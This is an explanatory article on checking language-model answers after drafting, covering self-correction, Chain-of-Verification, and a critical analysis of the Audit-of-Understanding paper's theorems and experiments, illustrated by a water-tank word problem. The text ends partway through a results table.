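# Checking a language model's answer after it is written, and the assumptions that survive the check

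## How a language model's answer gets checked

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The text reads fluently whether or not it is right, so researchers and software companies have built many ways to check an answer after it is written and then repair it. Such a check is called post-hoc verification, and the unchecked answer is called the draft. The checker can be the same model with a new instruction, a second model, a program such as a test suite, or a person.

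*Audit-of-Understanding* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues, 2025) argues that checking an answer after it is written comes too late, because an assumption the question doesn't support may already have shaped the answer. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) reports that a model can remove many of its own factual errors after drafting an answer, and that it removes more when it answers the checking questions without seeing the draft.

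### One token at a time

Software first cuts a question into tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. The model then computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text until it draws a token that marks the end. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the words "three plus two is". The model continues with "five" because that was the common continuation in its training text. If "minus" replaces "plus", "one" becomes likely instead. Reasoning models write a long chain of working before the answer, and they produce that working in the same way.

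As a language model writes, its input includes both the user's words and everything it has written so far, including any early guess. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of such guesses on GPT-4 and ChatGPT with 1,500 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out, such as whether a given number is prime. GPT-4 opened with "Yes" or "No" about 96% of the time, before any working. In one case it wrongly denied that 9677 is prime, then justified this by claiming that 13 × 745 = 9677 (the product is 9685). The researchers took the false claims out of such explanations and put them to the same model in a new conversation. GPT-4 recognised 87% of them as wrong, and ChatGPT 67%. Lack of knowledge can't explain most of those errors, since the same model could reject the claim when it was presented alone.

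Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the answer cut the error rate sharply, to zero on one of the three sets of questions. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained the same kind of knock-on error, now starting from a mistake in the reasoning steps. These percentages are for models from 2023 and do not carry over to current ones, although the mechanism does.

An early guess makes some continuations more likely but does not determine them. In a few cases, Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 admit and correct a mistake partway through an answer. If every token had a 1% chance of being wrong and no error could be undone, a 100-token answer would be entirely right only 37% of the time. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) treats this snowball argument as a point about how a model can fail to carry out a plan while writing, which leaves open whether the model has a good plan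 at each step.

### False statements and missing premises

In current usage, a hallucination is a plausible but false statement generated by a language model, as defined in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace the word to earlier uses in machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text, and in summarisation, where it meant a sentence the document did not support, even if the sentence was true. They propose choosing a reference for what is true, marking each claim in the answer as true, false or unknown against it, and saying the answer contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. Abdaljalil and colleagues use the word more broadly, for outputs that rely on assumptions the input neither gives nor entails.

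That broader sense covers unsupported assumptions, which are worth keeping separate. An unsupported assumption is a premise that the answer depends on, but that the question neither states nor implies and no evidence supports. Such a premise may be true. It may also be left unstated, and then a checker that goes through the answer claim by claim has nothing to mark. The scheme of Liu and colleagues would label the premise "unknown" only if the model wrote it down.

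*AssumptionMiner* (2026) examined 180 pieces of code written by language models and found at least two design choices in every task, with an average of 3.8, that the prompt had not asked for and the model had not reported to the developer. Many were probably harmless, since a program has to do something when, for example, its input is empty, but developers can't object to choices they don't know about.

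### The pump example

Suppose a user tells a language model that a tank holds 600 litres and that a pump removed 100 litres in its first hour, then asks how long it will be until the tank is empty. In its draft, the model divides 600 by 100 and answers 6 hours.

A checker that repeats the division gets 6 and passes the draft. A checker that compares each figure with the question also passes it, because both the 600 and the 100 appear there. Neither checks the assumption that the pump removes another 100 litres in every later hour, which the question doesn't state. If the hourly amount fell by a tenth each hour, emptying the tank would take almost nine hours. If it fell by a fifth each hour, the total removed would approach 500 litres and the tank would never empty. The question supports only a conditional answer, which is that the tank empties 6 hours from the start if the pump keeps up its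 first-hour rate. Otherwise, there isn't enough information to give a definite figure.

People often assume a constant rate, and in a school exercise that is usually what the teacher wants. *Students' Overreliance on Proportionality* (Van Dooren, De Bock and colleagues, 2004) cites several studies in which pupils finishing primary school were told that John's best time for 100 metres is 17 seconds and asked for his time over a kilometre. Over 90% answered 170 seconds. Strohmaier and colleagues tried classic problems of this sort on five OpenAI models. GPT-5, released in August 2025, gave acceptable answers to 80% of them, compared with 98% on a sample of ordinary grade-school problems. One of the classic problems asks how many 1.5-metre pieces of rope a man must tie together to stretch between poles 12 metres apart. Division gives eight, which leaves no rope for the knots. The five models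 made 25 attempts in total at this problem, and only one attempt, by GPT-5, was correct.

### The three things a check must do

A check corrects the pump answer only if it identifies the assumption of a constant rate, finds that the question does not support it, and removes its effect from the final answer. If any of these steps fails, the answer remains "6 hours".

A model can miss a flaw that it would often identify if asked about it directly. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models a picture and an instruction with a concealed flaw, such as a request involving an object that was not in the picture. OpenAI's o3 pointed out the flaw in 31.5% of cases, but answered correctly 83.5% of the time when asked a direct yes-or-no question about that type of flaw. The two figures are not directly comparable, because guessing would score about half on the yes-or-no question.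 The direct question also tells the model which flaw to look for, and a user who knew to ask "is the pump's rate constant?" would have little need for the checker.

There is no agreed standard for judging whether a text supports a conclusion. In the legal reasoning tasks of *Know Your Limits* (2026), models most often erred by treating a conclusion as following from a text that left it open. Human annotators disagreed mostly about whether a conclusion followed or was left open. Formal logic solvers made the opposite error, leaving cases open because nobody had written down an obvious rule. The pump question has the same difficulty. A strict enough judge would also object that the tank may not have been full or that somebody may be refilling it, and hardly any answer to an everyday question would pass that standard.

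Removal can fail even after the other two have succeeded. When Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o write out its reasoning, the reasoning identified the flaw in 40.9% of cases, but the final answer did so in only 17.7%. In the word-problem study, GPT-4.1 wrote that a count of −3 peaches was unusual but continued the calculation. Van Dooren and colleagues describe the same behaviour in children, some of whom realise that proportion doesn't fit the problem but give the proportional answer anyway because they feel that a word problem needs a numerical answer.

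### Who checks, and what the checker works from

Four arrangements cover most of the methods in use.

| Arrangement | What the checker works from | What it shares with the model that wrote the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same conversation | The question, the draft and any visible working | Training and context |
| Same model, new conversation | The draft, with or without the question | Training |
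| Second model | The draft, with or without the question | Possibly some training data |
| Outside tool | Whatever part of the draft it can run or look up | Usually nothing |

Researchers call it intrinsic self-correction when a model revises its own draft without outside feedback, such as test results, retrieved documents or the verdicts of proof-checking programs. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, makes this distinction and also separates checks on a finished answer from checks on each step as the model writes it. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) adds a category for models trained specially to correct answers. Some checkers, called verifiers, return a verdict or a score, while others, called critics, explain what is wrong.

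The table's middle column matters a good deal for unsupported assumptions. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared reviewers of code and documents containing planted errors, which are mistakes inserted so that the experimenter knows what there is to find. Some reviewers received the original request along with the work, and others received only the work. A checker that sees only "at 100 litres an hour, the tank empties in 6 hours" cannot tell whether the user supplied the constant rate or the model invented it, so it needs the question as well as the draft to catch unsupported assumptions. Seeing the model's earlier working, however, can bias the checker towards the same guess. Song also notes that using a different model as the checker changes the checker's ability as well as its independence, which makes any improvement hard to attribute.

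Outside tools don't share the model's habits. Anthropic's *Best practices*, its guide to the coding assistant Claude Code, recommends giving the assistant something it can run, such as a test suite, so that it gets a pass or a fail instead of stopping when the work merely looks finished. But a tool tests only what somebody built it to test. A calculator can confirm that 600 divided by 100 is 6, but not whether 600 and 100 were the right numbers to use.

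### Revising, choosing or starting again

When a check finds a problem, the model usually rewrites the answer with the draft still in view. This keeps whatever was good in the draft, but it also leaves the draft's assumption in the text the model is working from. In the pump example, a successful revision might add only the words "if the rate stays the same".

Another method is to have the model answer the question several times and select one answer by majority vote or a verifier's score. Kamoi and colleagues distinguish this from self-correction because no answer is revised, and because the method relies on the model producing a correct answer reasonably often. If ten samples all assume that the pump runs at a steady rate and give 6 hours, a majority vote selects that answer without testing the assumption.

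Restarting means discarding the draft and answering again from the question. This removes the influence of the old text but not the tendency that produced it, so a restart with the same prompt may well lead to 6 hours again. Anthropic advises users who have corrected the assistant more than twice on the same issue to clear the conversation and start again with a prompt that includes what they have learned. Here, the user would add to the prompt that the question gives the pump's rate for the first hour only.

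### Two kinds of wrong verdict

A false acceptance occurs when a checker passes a draft that is wrong or that rests on an unsupported assumption, as both checkers did with the pump. A false rejection occurs when a checker rejects a sound draft, for example by complaining about the pump's rate even though the question specified a steady 100 litres an hour. Anthropic warns that a code reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound. Stricter instructions tend to reduce false acceptances but increase false rejections, and each false rejection can prompt a revision that spoils a good answer.

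A fair test of a checking procedure counts both the wrong answers it corrects and the right answers it spoils. Let *a* be the share of drafts that are right, *f* the share of wrong drafts that the procedure corrects, and *b* the share of right drafts that it spoils. Accuracy after the check is *a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*f*, which is higher than *a* only when (1 − *a*)*f* is larger than *ab*. This gets harder to achieve as the drafts improve. If 90% of drafts are right, a procedure that spoils 2% of the right ones must correct 18% of the wrong ones to keep accuracy the same.

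*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports how often a model corrects its wrong answers and how often it replaces right ones with wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of all answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.5%. On logic puzzles where a proposed solution is easy to test, the same model corrected 17.9% and made no right answers wrong, and its accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%. Counting only the corrections would make the two results look like fairly similar successes.

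Even complete counts depend on the answer key. Strohmaier and colleagues drew 100 problems at random from SVAMP, a widely used collection of arithmetic word problems, and found that nine had missing information or described an impossible situation. If the key for the pump question is "6", a model that revises its draft from "6" to "the question does not settle this" is scored as changing a right answer to a wrong one. To measure whether checks catch unsupported assumptions, experimenters therefore need questions whose gaps they have already identified and a key that gives credit for pointing them out.

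## The formal argument that a later check comes too late

Abdaljalil and colleagues object to Chain-of-Verification and prompted critics in a single sentence, writing that unsupported assumptions "may already have influenced predictions". They devote the rest of the paper to an alternative, Audit-of-Understanding, in which the model examines its assumptions before it answers, and they prove a theorem about this method.

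Nobody disputes that assumptions shape drafts. The disagreement is about whether their influence lasts through the check and into the final answer.

### Listing, auditing and answering

Audit-of-Understanding consists of three prompts. The first instructs the model to list the assumptions, facts or subgoals it needs to reach a solution, numbered G1, G2 and so on, without solving the problem yet. The second gives the model the question and the list. The model must mark each item SUPPORTED or MISSING with a brief reason, using no outside knowledge and accepting only what the question states or clearly implies. The third gives it the question and the marked list, and instructs it to answer using only the SUPPORTED items and cite them by number. If a critical item is MISSING, the model should give a conditional answer or explain why no exact answer is possible.

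In a good run on the pump question from the previous section, the model would list three premises: the tank holds 600 litres (G1), the pump removed 100 litres in the first hour (G2), and the pump removes 100 litres in every later hour (G3). The audit would mark G1 and G2 as SUPPORTED and G3 as MISSING. The final answer would be that the tank empties 6 hours from the start if the rate stays the same, and that otherwise the question doesn't give enough information to determine the time.

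The same model does all three jobs, with no search engine, calculator or second model. The audit is therefore also a case of a model checking its own earlier text, and it can go wrong in the same ways as other such checks. Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge that a weak model may audit too strictly or too leniently.

The audit can also miss a premise because the model never lists it. If the list for the pump question contains only G1 and G2, every item passes and the model can divide 600 by 100. The rope problem in the previous section is harder still, because a model that omits the knots when it solves the problem will probably omit them when it lists what the solution requires.

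### The ordinary prediction and the constrained one

The formal part of the paper treats each premise as a variable that can take different states. The pump's later rate, for instance, might be constant, might fall slowly or might fall quickly. Let *Q* be the question, *y* a possible answer and *g* one complete assignment of states to all the listed premises. Abdaljalil and colleagues describe ordinary prompting as an average over these assignments:

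P(*y* | *Q*) = Σ P(*y* | *Q*, *g*) × P(*g* | *Q*), summed over every *g*.

In words, the probability of an answer is the average of its probabilities under each assignment, weighted by the probability the model gives that assignment. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.7 to a constant rate, 0.2 to a rate that falls by a tenth each hour, and 0.1 to a rate that falls by a fifth each hour. Only the constant rate leads to "6 hours", so that answer has a probability of 0.7. The slower fall leads to "almost nine hours", which has a probability of 0.2, and the faster fall leads to "never", which has a probability of 0.1.

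The audit divides the premises into a supported set, G⁺, and a rejected set, G⁻. The constrained prediction is the answer with the lowest expected loss given *Q* and G⁺, where loss is a penalty between 0 and 1. If every wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0, this is the answer with the highest P(*y* | *Q*, G⁺).

To calculate that probability when something essential is missing, however, the paper averages again, this time over the states of the rejected premises:

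P(*y* | *Q*, G⁺) = Σ P(*y* | *Q*, G⁺, *g*) × P(*g* | *Q*, G⁺), summed over every assignment *g* to G⁻.

For the pump, G⁺ contains the 600 litres and the 100 litres, both of which the question states. The later rate is in G⁻, and if its weights are still 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, then "6 hours" still has a probability of 0.7 and is still the most probable answer, so the audit has changed nothing. The same is true of any model whose probabilities are consistent, because it already gives probability 1 to whatever the question states or implies, and conditioning on something certain leaves every other probability unchanged. The two formulas can give different answers only when the model has not given probability 1 to the question's own facts, for example because it failed to take one of them into account.

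Abdaljalil and colleagues recognize part of this difficulty. They note that the weights on rejected premises need not reflect real evidence, and suggest choosing cautious weights or declining to answer when the answer depends too heavily on premises that the audit did not validate. Under their rule for declining, if the penalty for abstaining is λ, the model should abstain whenever its most probable answer has a probability of 1 − λ or less. With the weights above, it would decline the pump question if λ were 0.3 or lower and say "6 hours" if λ were higher. The protection therefore depends on the penalty and on having weights that reflect real evidence. A model that is 99% sure of a constant rate will answer "6 hours" under almost any penalty.

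### The reasoning trace and Theorem 1

The paper determines whether an answer depends on a premise by varying that premise while holding everything else fixed. A set of premises is a support set if changing the states of premises outside it never changes the probability of any answer. A support set is minimal if no smaller set inside it is also a support set. The reasoning trace consists of the premises that appear in every minimal support set, meaning those necessary for the answer. A hallucination event occurs when the trace contains at least one premise from G⁻.

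A draft that assumes a steady 100 litres an hour and divides has G3 in its trace, because the same procedure would have given almost nine hours if it had assumed that the rate fell by a tenth each hour. The draft hallucinates by this definition even if the pump did run at a steady rate. This fits the paper's broad use of the word.

Theorem 1 concerns an audit that never makes a mistake. It states that the reasoning trace of the constrained prediction then lies entirely within G⁺ and contains nothing from G⁻. The proof takes three steps:

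1. By construction, the constrained prediction depends only on *Q* and G⁺.
2. Take any two assignments that agree on G⁺ but differ on G⁻. The prediction must be the same for both.
3. G⁺ is therefore a support set, so the trace lies inside it and no rejected premise can be in the trace.

It follows at once that the probability of a hallucination event is zero.

The proof is valid, but its first step already assumes the conclusion. The theorem starts with a predictor defined to ignore the rejected premises, so it follows immediately that the predictor doesn't depend on them. The theorem gives no way to make a language model behave like that.

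Under the paper's definition of the trace, ordinary prompting never hallucinates either. A predictor that averages over the possible pump rates and outputs "6 hours" gives that answer whatever the actual rate is, so the rate is not in its trace. The paper's formula for ordinary prompting averages over every premise, which leaves the trace empty. Only a predictor that settles on one state and reasons from it can hallucinate. Real drafts often settle on one state, as when a model writes "at 100 litres an hour" and carries on, but the formula does not describe such drafts. Abdaljalil and colleagues say that their guarantee concerns the trace and that correctness still depends on the weights given to unvalidated premises.

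### The cost of an imperfect audit

Real audits make mistakes of both kinds, and a second result, Theorem 3, bounds the excess risk. This is the expected loss of the constrained prediction under an imperfect audit minus that of the best possible decision under a perfect one, and it is at most the sum of two terms.

The first term covers unsupported premises that the audit wrongly passes. Each premise contributes the product of three probabilities: that it is unsupported, that the audit passes it if it is unsupported, and that the answer then uses it. The term is the sum of these products. If there are five premises, each unsupported with probability 0.2, wrongly passed at a rate of 0.1 and then used at a rate of 0.8, each contributes 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.016, for a total of 0.08. If each wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, that is at most eight extra wrong answers per hundred questions.

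The second term covers sound premises that the audit wrongly rejects. Each premise contributes the product of the probability that the ideal answer would use it, the rate of wrong rejection, and the largest increase in loss that its absence can cause. If these values are 0.8, 0.05 and 0.5 for each of the same five premises, each contributes 0.02, so the second term is 0.10 and the total bound is 0.18. A stricter auditor might wrongly pass half as many premises but wrongly reject twice as many. The first term would then fall to 0.04 and the second would rise to 0.20, raising the bound to 0.24. The instruction to be "strict and conservative" in the second prompt therefore improves the bound only if it lowers the first term by more than it raises the second.

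The bound is loose, as the paper says, because it adds up losses that may overlap when the audit rejects several premises together. It covers only premises on the list, so it leaves out any loss from the unlisted pump rate. It also measures only how much worse a decision is than the best one available with a perfect audit, and even that best decision can often be wrong if the question leaves a lot open.

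Abdaljalil and colleagues do not measure either error rate for any model. A single rate may also be misleading, because Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, found that four open models objected to an invented premise 8 to 30 percentage points less often when it supplied a number they could calculate with. The assumed pump rate is a premise of that kind. In a side test on the smallest of the four, Madiraju had the model label each question as one to answer, query or reject before responding, and its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%. The test used one prompt on one small model, but it shows that auditing first can make a model less accurate.

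### The same audit, run later

Theorem 1 describes what a perfect audit achieves when it comes before the answer. Proving that a later audit must fail would also require showing that, after the audit, the final answer still depends on the draft. The paper does not prove this, and it is false for one common way of using a later audit.

Suppose a model has written a draft answer of "6 hours". A user then runs the first two Audit-of-Understanding prompts in a new conversation that contains the question but not the draft. The model lists G1, G2 and G3 and rejects G3. The user throws away the draft and has the model answer from the question and the supported premises. This prediction minimizes expected loss given *Q* and G⁺, the same expression as before, so it does not depend on the draft. If both audits find the same premises and judge them alike, restarting after the draft gives the same prediction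 as auditing in advance, and the only difference is the extra computation used to write the draft.

A later audit can therefore do anything that a prior one can, as long as a restart follows it. It can also use the draft, which a prior audit doesn't have. If the model writes "at 100 litres an hour for the remaining five hours", a checker may notice the assumption of a constant rate even if the model would never have listed it beforehand. But reading the draft may also lead the checker to accept the constant rate as obvious. Which effect is larger depends on the model and the task, and no theorem about perfect audits can determine it.

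Abdaljalil and colleagues could reasonably reply that systems in use seldom start over. These systems usually ask the model to improve what it has already written, and the argument is strong when applied to them.

### Revision keeps the draft as an input

In a revision, the model works from the question, the draft and whatever the checker reported. If the draft depends on the constant rate, the new answer can too, even though the audit rejected that assumption. The proof of Theorem 1 fails at its first step, because the prediction is no longer a function of *Q* and G⁺ alone. The revised answer isn't necessarily wrong, though, because a model can read a draft, see that one line is unjustified and write a proper conditional answer.

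Keeping the draft lets the model repair one part of its reasoning without producing the whole solution again. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a solution that fails to exclude one possibility, which a critique can point out and the model can then fix. The survey also warns that if the critique rests on the same misconception as the draft, the revision may only rephrase the error. Even a correct critique is not always enough. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that models went on making errors similar to those in a draft that the prompt had explicitly called wrong.

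Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, offer a way to put a number on the draft's hold. For a given question, let *k* be the probability that a right answer stays right after revision and *c* the probability that a wrong answer becomes right. Then

new accuracy = (*k* − *c*) × old accuracy + *c*.

The difference *k* − *c* measures how much the new answer depends on the old one. For a restart it is zero, because the chance of getting the question right is the same whether the discarded draft was right or wrong. Suppose that *k* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.2. After one revision, the model's accuracy falls from 80% to 76% on a question it first answers correctly 80% of the time, and rises from 40% to 48% on one it first answers correctly 40% of the time. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 28, and to about 7 after five revisions. Both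 accuracies approach the same limit, *c*/(1 − *k* + *c*), which here is 67%.

Under this formula, the influence of the first draft fades as long as the model keeps revising, so "too late" is too strong even for revision. Yang and colleagues tested the formula on eight models and eight sets of questions. Each model revised its answer five times, seeing only the most recent version each time. The accuracy they predicted from a single round stayed close to the accuracy they observed. When they changed the starting accuracy, the final accuracy was the same.

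The limit itself may be low, though. If a model that is asked again almost never drops the assumption of a constant rate, *c* for the pump question might be 0.01, and with *k* still at 0.9 the limit is 9%. The cause is the model's habit, which would produce the same assumption on a first attempt, a tenth revision or a restart without an audit. The formula also assumes that *k* and *c* stay the same from round to round. Yang and colleagues checked this for accuracy on ordinary benchmarks, but not for unsupported assumptions.

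*Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2026) directly compares revising an answer with starting afresh, on 25,870 factual questions. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, first answered from memory. A search system then supplied five passages from Wikipedia, and the model either revised its draft using them or wrote a new answer from the question and the passages without seeing the draft. The researchers repeated this with three search systems.

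| What the system returned (Llama 3.1 8B) | Accuracy across the three search systems |
|---|---|
| The draft, always | 47.4% |
| The revision, always | 53.7% to 57.8% |
| The fresh answer, always | 49.1% to 55.9% |
| Draft or revision, chosen by a trained selector | 55.0% to 59.0% |
| Draft or fresh answer, chosen by a trained selector | 57.1% to 61.1% |

Always revising the draft worked better than always starting again. Revision corrected 9% to 13% of all drafts and changed about 3% from right to wrong. In one case, the draft correctly named Anne Boleyn as Henry VIII's second wife and the top passage confirmed it, but the revision changed the answer to Anne of Cleves, whom the passage mentioned later.

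Once a selector could choose which answer to keep, the fresh answer became more useful than the revision, by about two points. It was right more often on the questions the draft got wrong. Letting the selector choose the revision as well did not help significantly. With a second model, OLMo 3 7B, always using the fresh answer was better than always using the revision even without a selector, and with a selector the advantage grew to between 4.0 and 4.6 points.

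These were factual questions with documents to consult, so the results give little direct evidence about hidden premises. They show, however, that a draft can be worth keeping as a candidate even if it is a poor starting point for the next answer. A system that discards every draft would lose some correct answers.

### Choosing among several drafts

A third use of a later check is to have the model answer several times and return only an answer that the checker accepts. No draft influences any other, so the argument about lingering influence doesn't apply. The method's success depends on how well the checker tells drafts that rest on an unsupported assumption from those that don't.

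The following calculation is this reference's own. Let *p* be the share of drafts that are unsound. Let *a* be the rate at which the checker accepts sound drafts and *b* the rate at which it accepts unsound ones (the letters *a* and *b* had other meanings in the previous section). Out of all drafts, a share *pb* is unsound and accepted, and a share (1 − *p*)*a* is sound and accepted. The unsound share of the accepted answers is therefore

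*pb* / (*pb* + (1 − *p*)*a*).

Suppose 40% of drafts are unsound and the checker accepts 90% of the sound ones. If it accepts half of the unsound ones, the unsound share among accepted answers falls from 40% to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.54), or 27%. If it accepts 90% of the unsound ones too, the share stays at 0.36/(0.36 + 0.54), or 40%. The check helps only if the acceptance rate for unsound drafts, *b*, is smaller than the rate for sound ones, *a*.

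A checker that repeats the division in the pump example has *b* equal to *a* because it cannot detect the assumed rate. A checker biased toward definite numbers could do worse. It might accept 90% of the answers that say "6 hours" and only 60% of the careful conditional ones, and half of the accepted answers would then be unsound.

Drawing more samples does not get round this. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proved an exact formula for a system that draws *N* answers and returns one of the accepted ones at random. It assumes that the samples for a given question are independent of each other. Written in the letters used here, with *s* for the total share of drafts that the checker accepts, the probability of returning a sound answer is

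((1 − *p*)*a* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*).

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are sound, which doesn't depend on *N*. The second is the chance that the checker accepts at least one answer, which approaches 1 as *N* grows. The table applies both formulas with *p* = 0.4 and *a* = 0.9.

| Unsound drafts accepted (*b*) | Unsound share of accepted answers | Chance of returning a sound answer from five samples |
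|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 92% |
| 50% | 27% | 73% |
| 90% | 40% | 60% |
| 100% | 43% | 57% |

In every row there is a 99% chance that at least one of the five samples is sound, but the system often returns an unsound one. Iyengar shows the same gap in published data for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, a set of competition problems. With enough samples, at least one answer was right for 98% of the problems, but a majority vote picked the right answer for only about 43%.

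These figures treat all questions alike, but on some questions nearly every answer makes the same assumption. If 98% of a model's answers to the pump question assume a constant rate, a checker that accepts 90% of sound drafts and 50% of unsound ones still leaves 96% of the accepted answers unsound. It then makes more sense to restart with the audit's findings in the prompt than to keep sampling, because the findings change the share of drafts that are unsound.

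The acceptance formula does not depend on when the check takes place, so it applies equally to premises audited before any answer exists. If 20% of premises are unsupported and the auditor passes 10% of those and 95% of the rest, 2.6% of the premises that pass are unsupported. This is better than the figures for whole drafts because the auditor in this invented example is good at telling unsupported premises from sound ones. An early auditor that passed both kinds equally often would be as useless as a late checker that did the same.

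### Rejected premises stay in the third prompt

The implementation of Audit-of-Understanding departs from the most important condition of Theorem 1, that the final prediction be independent of everything in G⁻. The third prompt gives the model the whole audited list, including the rejected premises, which are marked MISSING. For the pump question, the model receives "the pump removes 100 litres in every later hour" immediately before it answers.

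The rejected premise is therefore one of the inputs to the answer. The instruction to use only the SUPPORTED items may well lead the model to disregard the others, but the theorem requires a guarantee that it will. If an assumption in a draft can affect what the model writes next, so can the same assumption in a list. Cheng and colleagues found that labeling a draft "incorrect" doesn't cancel its influence, which gives some reason for concern, although they studied complete failed solutions, not single premises marked as missing.

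One practical reason to leave the rejected premises in is that a model can't write "6 hours if the rate stays the same" without mentioning the rate, and that answer helps a user more than a bare refusal. Deleting G3 from the list would bring the prompt closer to satisfying the theorem, but not fully, because the question itself could still lead the model to assume a constant rate. It would also remove the reminder that the rate is unknown. The paper doesn't compare the two versions of the prompt, so there is no evidence on which works better.

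### The experiments

Abdaljalil and colleagues tested the method on three small open models: Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-7B and Phi-3.5 Mini. The questions came from three collections of arithmetic word problems. GSM8K and MultiArith contain problems that take several steps, and SVAMP has simpler ones at about the level of a ten-year-old. The paper compares Audit-of-Understanding with three other ways of getting a model to reason:

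- chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its steps before the answer
- self-consistency, which samples 20 chains of thought and returns the most common answer
- CoT-decoding, which gives no instruction to reason and looks for reasoning among alternative continuations

With Audit-of-Understanding, Mistral-7B correctly answered 48% of GSM8K, 64% of MultiArith and 74% of SVAMP, and DeepSeek-7B correctly answered 90%, 52% and 68%. The method matched or beat the best of the other three methods in every case, but the gains were marginal with Phi-3.5, the strongest model.

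The abstract reports improvements of up to 30% on GSM8K and 45% on MultiArith, but the largest gains are over weak baselines. On Mistral-7B the gain over plain chain-of-thought was 4% to 8%. The 45% on MultiArith is the margin over self-consistency, which often did worse in these tests than a single chain of thought. Self-consistency is designed to improve on single chains, so this suggests that something in the set-up didn't suit it. DeepSeek-7B's scores are also odd, since it did far better on GSM8K than on MultiArith, which is generally easier. It isn't clear which DeepSeek model was tested, because the paper links to an older chat model but cites the report on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

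Even if every number is right, the experiments measure only whether the final answer matches the answer key. The abstract also claims better faithfulness, meaning fewer answers that rest on unsupported premises, but the paper doesn't report how often the models listed an unsupported premise, how often the audit caught one, or how often a rejected premise appeared in the answer anyway. The experiments also don't test the method without the audit. Writing down the relevant facts before calculating could help a small model by itself, so without that comparison the experiments can't show that rejecting assumptions caused the gains.

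The choice of questions makes this harder still. Most problems in these collections contain everything needed to solve them, so a sound audit has little to reject. When a problem does lack information, as some in SVAMP do, a model that followed the third prompt and gave a conditional answer could be marked wrong.

The paper discusses Chain-of-Verification, self-critique and trained critics as earlier work, but its baselines include no check made after the answer. Its claim that such checks come too late is therefore untested. A test would need questions with known gaps, and would run the same listing and auditing prompts on the same model, before the draft in one group and after it in another. In the second group, half of the answers would have to be revised and half restarted, because the formal argument applies to revisions but not to restarts.

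## Chain-of-Verification on factual questions

Chain-of-Verification rewrites a draft, so the draft may still influence the final answer. Dhuliawala and colleagues observed that a model tends to repeat false statements already in its context, so they designed versions of the method that hide the draft from the model during checking.

### The four steps

The paper illustrates the method with the request "Name some politicians who were born in NY, New York", which ChatGPT got wrong in 2023.

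1. **Draft.** The model answers as usual. Its list begins with Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg.
2. **Plan.** The model receives the request and the draft, and writes questions that could expose mistakes, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. **Answer.** The model answers these questions. It places Clinton's birth in Chicago, Trump's in Queens, New York City, and Bloomberg's in Boston.
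4. **Rewrite.** The model receives the draft with the questions and answers, and writes a final version. The new list drops Clinton and Bloomberg, keeps Trump and includes Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

The same model does all of this from memory, without a search engine. Clinton was a senator for New York and Bloomberg was the city's mayor, which is probably why their names came up. The original request gives a city and asks for people, so anyone closely associated with the city is a likely continuation, while the checking question asks for one fact about one person.

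### What each prompt contains

Dhuliawala and colleagues compare four versions, which differ mainly in what the model can read while it answers the checking questions.

| Version | In view while the model answers | Separate comparison with the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | The request, the draft and all the questions | No |
| Two-step | All the questions, without the draft | No |
| Factored | One question at a time, without the draft | No |
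| Factor+revise | One question at a time, without the draft | Yes, one prompt per fact |

In the joint version, a single prompt produces both the questions and the answers, so the model can copy a claim from the draft. The two-step version removes the draft, but the model can still read its earlier answers while it writes the later ones. The factored version prevents this too, but it needs many more prompts, which can run at the same time.

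Factor+revise adds a step before the rewrite. The model receives one fact from the draft with the matching question and answer, and labels the fact consistent, partially consistent or inconsistent. This step can go wrong even if every answer is right. In the paper's example, a draft mentions the US annexation of Texas in 1845, the checking question is when Texas seceded from Mexico, and the answer is 1836. Both dates are correct because they belong to different events, but the paper treats them as an inconsistency that the step should detect. Removing the 1845 date would therefore be a false rejection.

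In every version, the final prompt contains the draft. It introduces the answers to the checking questions with the words "From another source", although the same model wrote them.

### The 2023 results

Dhuliawala and colleagues used Llama 65B, an open model that Meta had not trained to follow instructions, so each prompt included three worked examples. They tested it on four tasks:

- Wikidata: 56 questions asking for people of a given profession born in a given city
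- Wiki-Category: 55 harder list questions, such as one asking for Mexican animated horror films
- MultiSpanQA: 418 questions with several short answers, such as who invented the first printing press and in what year
- biographies, scored with FACTSCORE, a program that splits a text into single facts and estimates the share that Wikipedia supports

Precision is the share of an answer's items that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct items that the answer includes. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

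| Llama 65B | Draft | Joint | Two-step | Factored | Factor+revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata, precision | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| Wikidata, right names per answer | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.38 | – |
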